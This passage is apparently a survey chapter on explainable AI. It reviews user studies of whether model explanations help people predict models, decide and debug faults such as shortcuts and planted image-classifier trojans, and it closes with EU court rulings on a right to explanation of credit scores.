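An auditor can test an explanation by running the model again, but a doctor or a loan officer usually has to decide with only the explanation in front of her. Suppose a loan officer sees a refused applicant's score with an explanation and can overrule the model. The explanation could help her predict how the model would score other applicants, or help her make better decisions by overruling the model only when it is wrong. Or it could only change how much she trusts the model.

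Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. But the officer could know exactly how the formula treats debt without knowing whether this applicant would repay. And if she trusts the model more, she may accept its mistakes along with its correct refusals.

### Predicting what the model will do

Explanations can easily look good in a test of simulatability, where people predict a model's output. If people see the explanation of that same output before they predict it, the explanation may reveal the answer. LIME's weights and constant, for example, add up to roughly the model's output. People may also do well by guessing the right answer to the task, since a good model usually gives it too. In the anchors experiment, students could skip the cases they found hard.

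Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and used two models. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student saw 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next, the student saw explanations of the same 16 examples and predicted again. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer. They also had to answer every question.

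In a second test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

Before seeing explanations, students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. A method that compared the input with a similar training example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. The other effects were unclear, including those of anchors and of a display combining several kinds of explanation. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. It also made 20 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

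One of the failures shows how an explanation can be correct but unhelpful. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the model judged it negative, which only 7 of 13 answers got right. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so students couldn't use it to predict the output for a sentence without that word. LIME gave five words tiny weights, so students had no reason to expect from them that changing three of those words would reverse the output.

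Images are harder still. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would classify each of 14 pictures as containing a cat or a horse. For each picture, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for those similar pictures. This half was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the other half, a barely significant difference.

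Even the better result is poor, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right, and they did worse than chance on the pictures it got wrong. The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants were asked what the network was sensitive to, things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features named by those with maps and 55% of those named by people without. People with maps mentioned the background and colour less often, although a network may well use both.

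### Where to look and what to look for

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,150 online participants, which found that the same methods helped with some pictures but not others. Participants saw examples with the network's outputs and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's outputs for new pictures shown without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps that did not depend on the network, to control for the possibility that any coloured picture makes people pay more attention.

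There were three tasks. In one, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a network distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit. A dagger marks a statistically significant gain.

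| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last session, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of the network's outputs on images of huskies and wolves, against 63% for participants without maps. No method helped participants predict its outputs on images of foxes.

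Colin and colleagues give a reason much like Rudin's objection to saliency maps, that a map shows which part of an image the network used but not what about that part mattered. A reader who sees the snow behind a wolf highlighted can guess the rule, but one who sees a fox's ears highlighted still doesn't know whether their width, colour or shape mattered. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This correlation across three tasks is suggestive at best, but it also fits the case of the cats and horses. Explanations of tabular data have less of this problem because a feature such as "debt" comes with a value, which may be partly why LIME helped Hase and Bansal's students with the income data but not with the reviews.

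### How correct does the explanation have to be?

In the same experiment, the maps with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. But the methods also produced maps that looked very different, so a faithful map may have been less useful only because it was harder to read. The result therefore doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant to users.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the correctness of heat maps while keeping their appearance constant. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Other parts of the line had similar bumps, so people needed the heat map to find the right stretch. The researchers shifted the highlighted region so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. After 20 practice rounds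 with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new lines, again with heat maps.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower with maps at 70% and 55% correctness than with fully correct maps, but did not differ meaningfully between those two levels. The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive, since the true difference in accuracy could have been anything from a loss of 15 points to a small gain. This range matters because competing explanation methods may well differ by about that much.

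Of the 51 participants given perfect maps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, but many others stayed near chance. The maps showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could state the rule, so people can sometimes predict a model without being able to describe it.

The study shows that a map's correctness can affect understanding when everything else stays the same, which comparisons between existing methods could not show. It had no group without maps, so it can't show whether a map that is 55% correct is worse than no map.

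### How people read the numbers

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use attributions. They had 20 students think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from five features, such as the alcohol and sulphate content of a wine. Some students saw signed attributions, with bars for and against each label, while others saw importance scores, which had no negative values.

Everyone who saw signed attributions ended up adding the bars for each label and choosing the label with the larger total. Students who saw importance scores used several strategies. Some guessed the direction of each feature's effect and added up the scores. Some remembered earlier wines with similar values for the most important features. Others looked for patterns in the scores, such as alcohol mattering more than acidity, and ignored the feature values. A few found the scores confusing and went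 back to the features that had seemed to matter before.

The researchers turned these strategies into computer models of a person with limited memory, and fitted them to the answers of 335 online participants on three data sets. When people saw importance scores, the adding strategy fitted best in 37–39% of sessions, depending on the data set. A strategy that ignored the explanation fitted best in another 22–35%. Adding gave the most accurate predictions, and ignoring the explanation gave the least accurate. However, the researchers inferred these strategies from people's answers, and random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants.

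Getting a model's output right by adding up the attributions doesn't show that a person understands the model. Attributions that satisfy completeness sum to the output, so the task takes only arithmetic. A loan officer could add up the refused applicant's attributions and get the right score without knowing that job security counts only in combination with income.

The better evidence comes from questions that Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked without showing explanations. People who had practised with attributions or importance scores generally still did better on these questions than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something they could apply to new cases, at least for models with five features.

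To use an explanation, people also have to understand the features it names. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, point out that an applicant told that her "income" and "character" were too low will understand "income" but may have no idea what "character" means. Using responses from 1,440 people, they developed questionnaires to measure how well users think they understand a feature before anyone builds a model with it. A feature that users confidently misunderstand would therefore still score well.

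### Making better decisions

People who understand a model don't necessarily use it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, who estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everything else was the same, including the predicted prices for ordinary apartments.

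People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients were worst, worse even than people who saw none. But seeing the simple model didn't make people follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box. People with a model did better than people without one, but on ordinary apartments they would have done better still by copying its answers.

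The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in answers, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new participants.

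These models were readable themselves, rather than black boxes with post-hoc explanations. The result therefore also bears on Rudin's proposal, since it suggests that being able to read a model may not help people catch its mistakes.

Studies of post-hoc explanations have given similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations gave no further improvement over showing the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

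*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heat maps with a much simpler aid, showing people the most similar training pictures. In the study, 320 lay people and 11 experts decided whether a network had labelled pictures correctly. The heat maps were no more effective than the similar pictures. When the task was to tell apart dog breeds, which again differ in details that a map can locate but not describe, people with heat maps did worse than the network alone.

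The participants in most of these experiments had little at stake and no special training. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw predictions from a reasonably good model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. The biased model relied on things like the patient's age. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps over the chest X-rays.

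| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Good model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Good model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have been most useful with the biased model, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. They recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, and the true effect could have been anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps didn't protect clinicians from a bad model, though the study doesn't show that they were useless. The clinicians were also reading short case descriptions, not treating patients, and might check more carefully in a hospital.

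Pooled results also show no clear benefit from explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. An earlier analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) directly compared AI advice with and without explanations and also found no effect on people's performance. These averages combine very different tasks and explanations, so some explanations could still help.

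### Trust without understanding

People may trust a model more after seeing an explanation, even an uninformative one. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe two studies. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake reviews with a program's help. Highlighting words in the review increased people's trust in the program's predictions, even when the highlighted words were random. In the other, by Bussone and colleagues, primary-care doctors diagnosed balance disorders with a system's help. Those who received fuller explanations relied too much on the system, even though they knew it could be wrong.

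Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *HIVE*, a study of visual explanations with nearly 1,000 participants. They showed people a network's prediction with an explanation and asked whether the prediction was correct. People tended to believe the prediction even when it was wrong. Two of the four explanation methods compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, as Rudin's bird network does, so the problem extends beyond post-hoc heat maps.

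Users' ratings of explanations aren't a good guide to whether the explanations help them. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave its output. Students who gave higher ratings weren't detectably better at predicting the model's output afterwards, though the study couldn't rule out a modest relationship. The combined display was among the highest-rated explanations but had no clear benefit.

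Baer and colleagues saw a similar gap. With fully correct maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With maps that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guessing. Ratings were related to performance only when the maps were fully correct, and people using a real system can't tell whether its maps are correct.

People's stated trust in a model may not match how much they rely on it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple model's coefficients reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people given the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow the predictions any more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show whether people rely on a model too much or too little.

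### When checking is cheap

Some experiments find that explanations reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference, because people could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, an explanation that made the answer much easier to check reduced over-reliance. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less. People also over-relied on the AI less when they could earn more by being right.

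Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of important features rarely allows that kind of check. For example, a heat map over a lung shows that the network used the lung, but the doctor still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

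This would explain much of the conflict between the studies. In the husky task, people had to predict the model, and the map showed them nearly all they needed. To judge whether a model is right, people also need to know about the world. An explanation that helps people predict a model is therefore only weak evidence that it will improve their decisions. Using lay participants also complicates the comparison. They may learn from a map of an unfamiliar leaf that would teach a botanist nothing, but they lack the knowledge to notice when a map makes no medical sense.

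How people receive an explanation seems to matter too. In the third apartment experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients were then better at correcting its mistakes than similar people in the first two experiments. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a message that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. They think people had been too busy with the numbers to notice the three bathrooms.

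The loan officer would face the same problem, because an attribution of −15 to debt doesn't help her decide whether the applicant will repay. But if the explanation also gives the recorded debt, she can compare it with the applicant's bank statement in a minute and correct any error. She is more likely to notice a mistake if she reads the bank statement before she sees the score.

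## Do explanations help developers find faults?

Unlike a loan officer, a developer can follow up anything odd in an explanation by altering inputs, collecting more data or retraining the model. An explanation that is often misleading can therefore still be useful to her, as long as it sometimes leads her to a fault she would have missed and doesn't produce more false leads than she has time to check.

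### Snow, and the word "Posting"

The best-known success is in the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that all the wolves had snow in the background and none of the huskies did. They then showed ten new pictures and the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures.

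| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but nearly half the students had already thought of snow, and the researchers had introduced the fault deliberately. No group looked a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from having more time to think. The students never saw explanations of a classifier that worked properly, so we can't tell from the study how often LIME would have made them distrust one.

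The LIME paper's experiments with newsgroup posts are better evidence, because nobody planted that fault. The classifier that relied on words like "Posting" correctly classified 94.0% of held-out posts, but only 57.3% of separately collected web pages on the same two subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on posts and 69.0% on web pages, so anyone who compared the two on held-out posts would have chosen the worse one. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one from LIME's explanations of a few posts. They also did fairly well with a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the output changes, but they did better with LIME.

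Other participants repaired the worse classifier. They read explanations, marked words that seemed irrelevant and passed the retrained classifier on to new participants. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes altogether, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. This is unusually easy with text, since anyone who sees "Posting" highlighted can tell that it has nothing to do with atheism.

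### A tag on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault in a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. They compared two classifiers that recognised horses well. The LRP maps for one, a deep network, highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the other, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

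The researchers then tested this lead by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's output but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These experiments are much stronger evidence than the maps, but without the maps the researchers might never have thought to run them.

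In another case, a network learned to play a pinball video game better than people. The important clue was that the LRP maps stopped highlighting the flippers as training went on. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch for ever. That is a good strategy in the video game, but a real pinball machine would end the turn.

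### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks seemed accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals, and explanation methods indicated that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers saw the drop in performance before they looked for the shortcuts, so the explanations helped to diagnose a fault that ordinary testing had already exposed.

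However, DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can do well on X-rays from other hospitals and still rely on a shortcut, which could happen if those X-rays contain the same shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position and text on the image as typical shortcuts, and calls shortcut learning a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models. It recommends checking the data thoroughly before training a model.

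Researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining a model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network might learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large data sets when the researchers excluded X-rays with drains. To run this test, researchers must first think of drains as a possible shortcut.

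*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 X-rays in a data set from the others, the data set contains that shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open data set assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three data sets curated by medical professionals. A heat map would probably have missed them, because sharpness and contrast affect the whole picture rather than a particular region. A developer would still have to check whether her own network uses a shortcut found in the data.

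### Looking at many maps together

A developer who looks at only a few maps may not see a map that reveals the fault. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so ten random horse pictures would include at least one with the tag about 89% of the time. If only 1% had the tag, ten pictures would include one less than 10% of the time, and the developer would need about 300 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one.

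Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore sorted the maps by computer, using a method called SpRAy. It relies on spectral clustering, which links each map to the maps most like it and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that records the links. If the maps formed four separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the number of eigenvalues before the first large gap suggests how many groups there are.

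SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse maps. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other signs of riding. The other two contained source tags, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. A person still had to look at a few maps from each group and decide which showed legitimate reasons for the label "horse".

SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, its output changed a lot. The maps had probably highlighted the padding all along, but blue padding beside an aeroplane is easy to mistake for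 sky.

This is the best evidence in this literature for combining maps, because the same researchers had already looked at maps for all 20 classes and missed the fault. But it is a single discovery, and they didn't compare developers given sorted maps with developers given unsorted ones.

### Planting faults on purpose

In the newsgroup, horse and aeroplane cases, an explanation suggested a fault and an experiment or new data confirmed it. But published discoveries can't show how often explanations miss faults, because few researchers publish papers about heat maps that revealed nothing. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults and see whether explanations reveal them.

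In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and compared the maps from 15 attribution methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, the labels the classifier predicted, and maps from one of three gradient methods. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier.

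| Planted fault | What the maps showed | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| A background that always went with the label | The background stood out | Unsure about the classifier |
| Wrong labels on some training pictures | Much the same as with the right labels | Rejected it, mainly because of its predictions |
| Random weights in place of trained ones | No change for guided backpropagation and some versions of LRP | Rejected it because of its predictions |
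| Pictures of a kind the network hadn't trained on | Sometimes looked normal | Rejected it because of its predictions |

For the first fault, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as though the animal were there, so it had learned the cue. The maps emphasised the background, but their similarity (SSIM) scores depended on what they were compared with. The scores were high, from 0.78 to 0.98, against a standard built partly from each method's own map of an empty background. Against a plain mask covering the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1.

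The participants' reactions are more discouraging. Most noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds didn't highlight what they expected. But the median ratings were 2 for the gradient and SmoothGrad and 3 for integrated gradients, and some people recommended the classifier anyway. Participants firmly rejected the other faulty classifiers, but they could have done so without the maps because the labels were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on maps in a field they know less well than dogs, because wrong labels would be harder to spot.

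### When nobody knows what to look for

The snow and the bamboo forest were easy to see in the pictures, but a developer may not know what cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations still help in that case. They trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To make faulty networks, they used training pictures in which one class appeared with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if no cue switched more than 10%.

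They first compared maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method's maps should match the ideal map for the faulty network but not for the sound one, which does not use the tag. The table gives the SSIM scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Pictures and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
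| Hands, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, faulty | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, sound | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag nearly as much when the network didn't rely on it as when it did. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps even matched the ideal map slightly better for the network that didn't rely on the tag. A developer who saw these maps could easily try to fix a fault that wasn't there. She could avoid this by removing the tag and running the network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses. All the methods struggled even more to reveal the blurred background, including when the researchers knew to look for it.

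Adebayo and colleagues represented a developer who doesn't know about the cue by comparing the faulty and sound networks' maps of pictures without it. They concluded that these maps wouldn't alert such a developer to the tag or the stripes, as one would expect, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The SSIM scores support this conclusion less clearly. Except with guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps of pictures without the tag scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, then, but a developer couldn't tell from the difference that a tag was the cause.

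This test combines two problems: not knowing what the cue is and not having any pictures that contain it. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't know about the source tag either, but they found it because it was in their pictures.

The paper's user study separates the two groups more directly. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. They saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training examples, predictions alone, or results from TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user has defined with examples.

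Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty networks a median rating of 4 out of 5, while each group with explanations gave them 3. The explanations had some effect, but not enough to make people reject the faulty networks. Influential training examples also lowered the rating of the sound networks to 3. With a warning, only the people using TCAV clearly rejected the faulty networks, giving them a median of 2. SmoothGrad gave little help even to people who knew what kind of fault to expect.

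*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. However, a person may not notice a difference between explanations that the score can detect, and a developer seldom has a sound network to compare with her own.

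### Hidden triggers and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested attribution methods on an easier task. They planted trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong output. For example, they trained a network to label any picture with a smiley face pasted on it a "bullfrog". For the trojans triggered by pasted patches, they altered one in every 3,000 training pictures, and each patch then caused the intended wrong output at least 92% of the time.

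They took 100 pictures that contained a trigger and measured how closely each method's map matched the trigger's position. Of the 16 methods, only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Five others, including the gradient and LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The other ten, including integrated gradients and LRP, didn't.

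Occlusion may have done well because a grey square can cover a whole patch at once. Casper and colleagues point out that it struggles with very small or large features and with groups of features. The scoring also penalises a map that highlights only the smiley's eyes, even if the eyes set off the trojan. No people took part in this test, and a developer might recognise a trigger from an untidy map that scored badly. Still, networks tend to learn trojans strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

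The pictures in this test already contained the trigger, and a developer looking for an unknown fault may not have such pictures. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that create pictures designed to produce a particular output. They asked 1,000 people to identify each trigger from eight options after seeing the created pictures. With the best methods, people did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but no method reached 50% on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

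Unlike attribution methods, these methods don't need pictures of the trigger. The paper concludes that they also achieve more, but the two tests measured success so differently that their results aren't directly comparable. A more convincing result is that one of the new methods found faults nobody had planted. It searches for ordinary photographs that make a network misclassify another picture when pasted into it. It found that adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could make the network classify the bicycle as a tricycle. The search starts from the error, so the developer doesn't have to recognise a fault in a map of a correct prediction.

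### How data scientists use the tools

Bhatt and colleagues reported in 2020 that organisations used explanations mostly to help their own engineers debug models, rather than to inform the people the models affected. It therefore matters a good deal whether the engineers read the explanations correctly.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied whether two popular tools help data scientists find faults: SHAP and InterpretML, which fits generalised additive models that people can read directly. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others try to uncover such problems with one of the tools, and surveyed 197 more. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them.

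A 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues, cited in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), found that people were better at debugging a model when their idea of how it works matched what it does. But Ribeiro and colleagues note that Kulesza's system explained naive Bayes, a simple text classifier that was already readable. The result may not hold for a deep network, where the explanation itself can be wrong.

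### Debugging language models

Most of the experiments with planted cues used pictures, but Bastings and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text classifiers in 2021. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the best attribution method in that experiment depended on the task, the cue and the data set. A developer who doesn't know the cue therefore can't know which method would reveal it. Casper and colleagues mention another use for attribution in debugging. A program that searches for texts that make a language model fail can use attribution to choose which words to change.

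Faults are also harder to find in models that write text or code, because they may be in any part of a long output. Vitale and colleagues argue that heat maps over single tokens are too fragmented for programmers, who think in terms of requirements and functions, so their tool, FeatureSHAP, scores whole parts of a prompt. They also describe CodeQ, an earlier tool that finds a small part of the input that is enough to account for a code model's prediction. Programmers found CodeQ's explanations informative, but the tool needs access to the model's internal states or its confidence in each token, which a company may not provide.

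The FeatureSHAP survey asked 37 professionals for their opinions of the explanations. A test of whether the explanations help with debugging would give faulty code to two groups of programmers, one with the tool and one without, and count the faults each group found. Both groups should be able to run the code, since that is how programmers normally check it. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that treats capital and lowercase letters the same, and FeatureSHAP gives that requirement almost no importance. The programmer can check whether the model ignored the requirement by running the function on "Apple" and "apple", which takes a few seconds and gives a definite answer.

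## Do these explanations satisfy the law?

An applicant who is refused credit usually can't run the lender's model herself, so she depends on what the law makes the lender tell her. In two judgments on credit scores since 2023, the EU's Court of Justice has settled much of the old dispute about the GDPR, but neither judgment assesses LIME, Shapley values or any other method by name.

### When the score is the decision

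The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when no person has a real part in the decision. That left a gap, because often one company calculates a score and another, such as a lender, acts on it. The scoring company could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

The Court closed the gap on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must therefore give the person the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

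Suppose an agency gives the refused applicant a score of 15, and the lender nearly always refuses people who score below 20. The agency has then made the decision in the Court's sense. But the agency may not know the lender's threshold. It could then explain her score but couldn't tell her that 20 would have been enough.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information made her credit standing look very good, so it seemed to contradict the assessment.

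Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the decision. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019. It still told CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK went to court again. This time the judges appointed an expert, who said that the agency owed her at least four things:

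- the personal data it had used;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the explanation. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced. The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A complicated system doesn't excuse the controller from this duty.

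The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. This is close to the functional test that Selbst and Powles proposed in 2017. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had acknowledged that courts might one day derive a right to explanation from the safeguards in Article 22. The Court found the right in Article 15 instead, and used recital 71 only to support that reading.

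Paragraph 62 is the most useful passage for anyone choosing an explanation method. In it, the Court suggests that, for profiling like the agency's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This closely matches the definition of a counterfactual explanation.

### Trade secrets and false explanations

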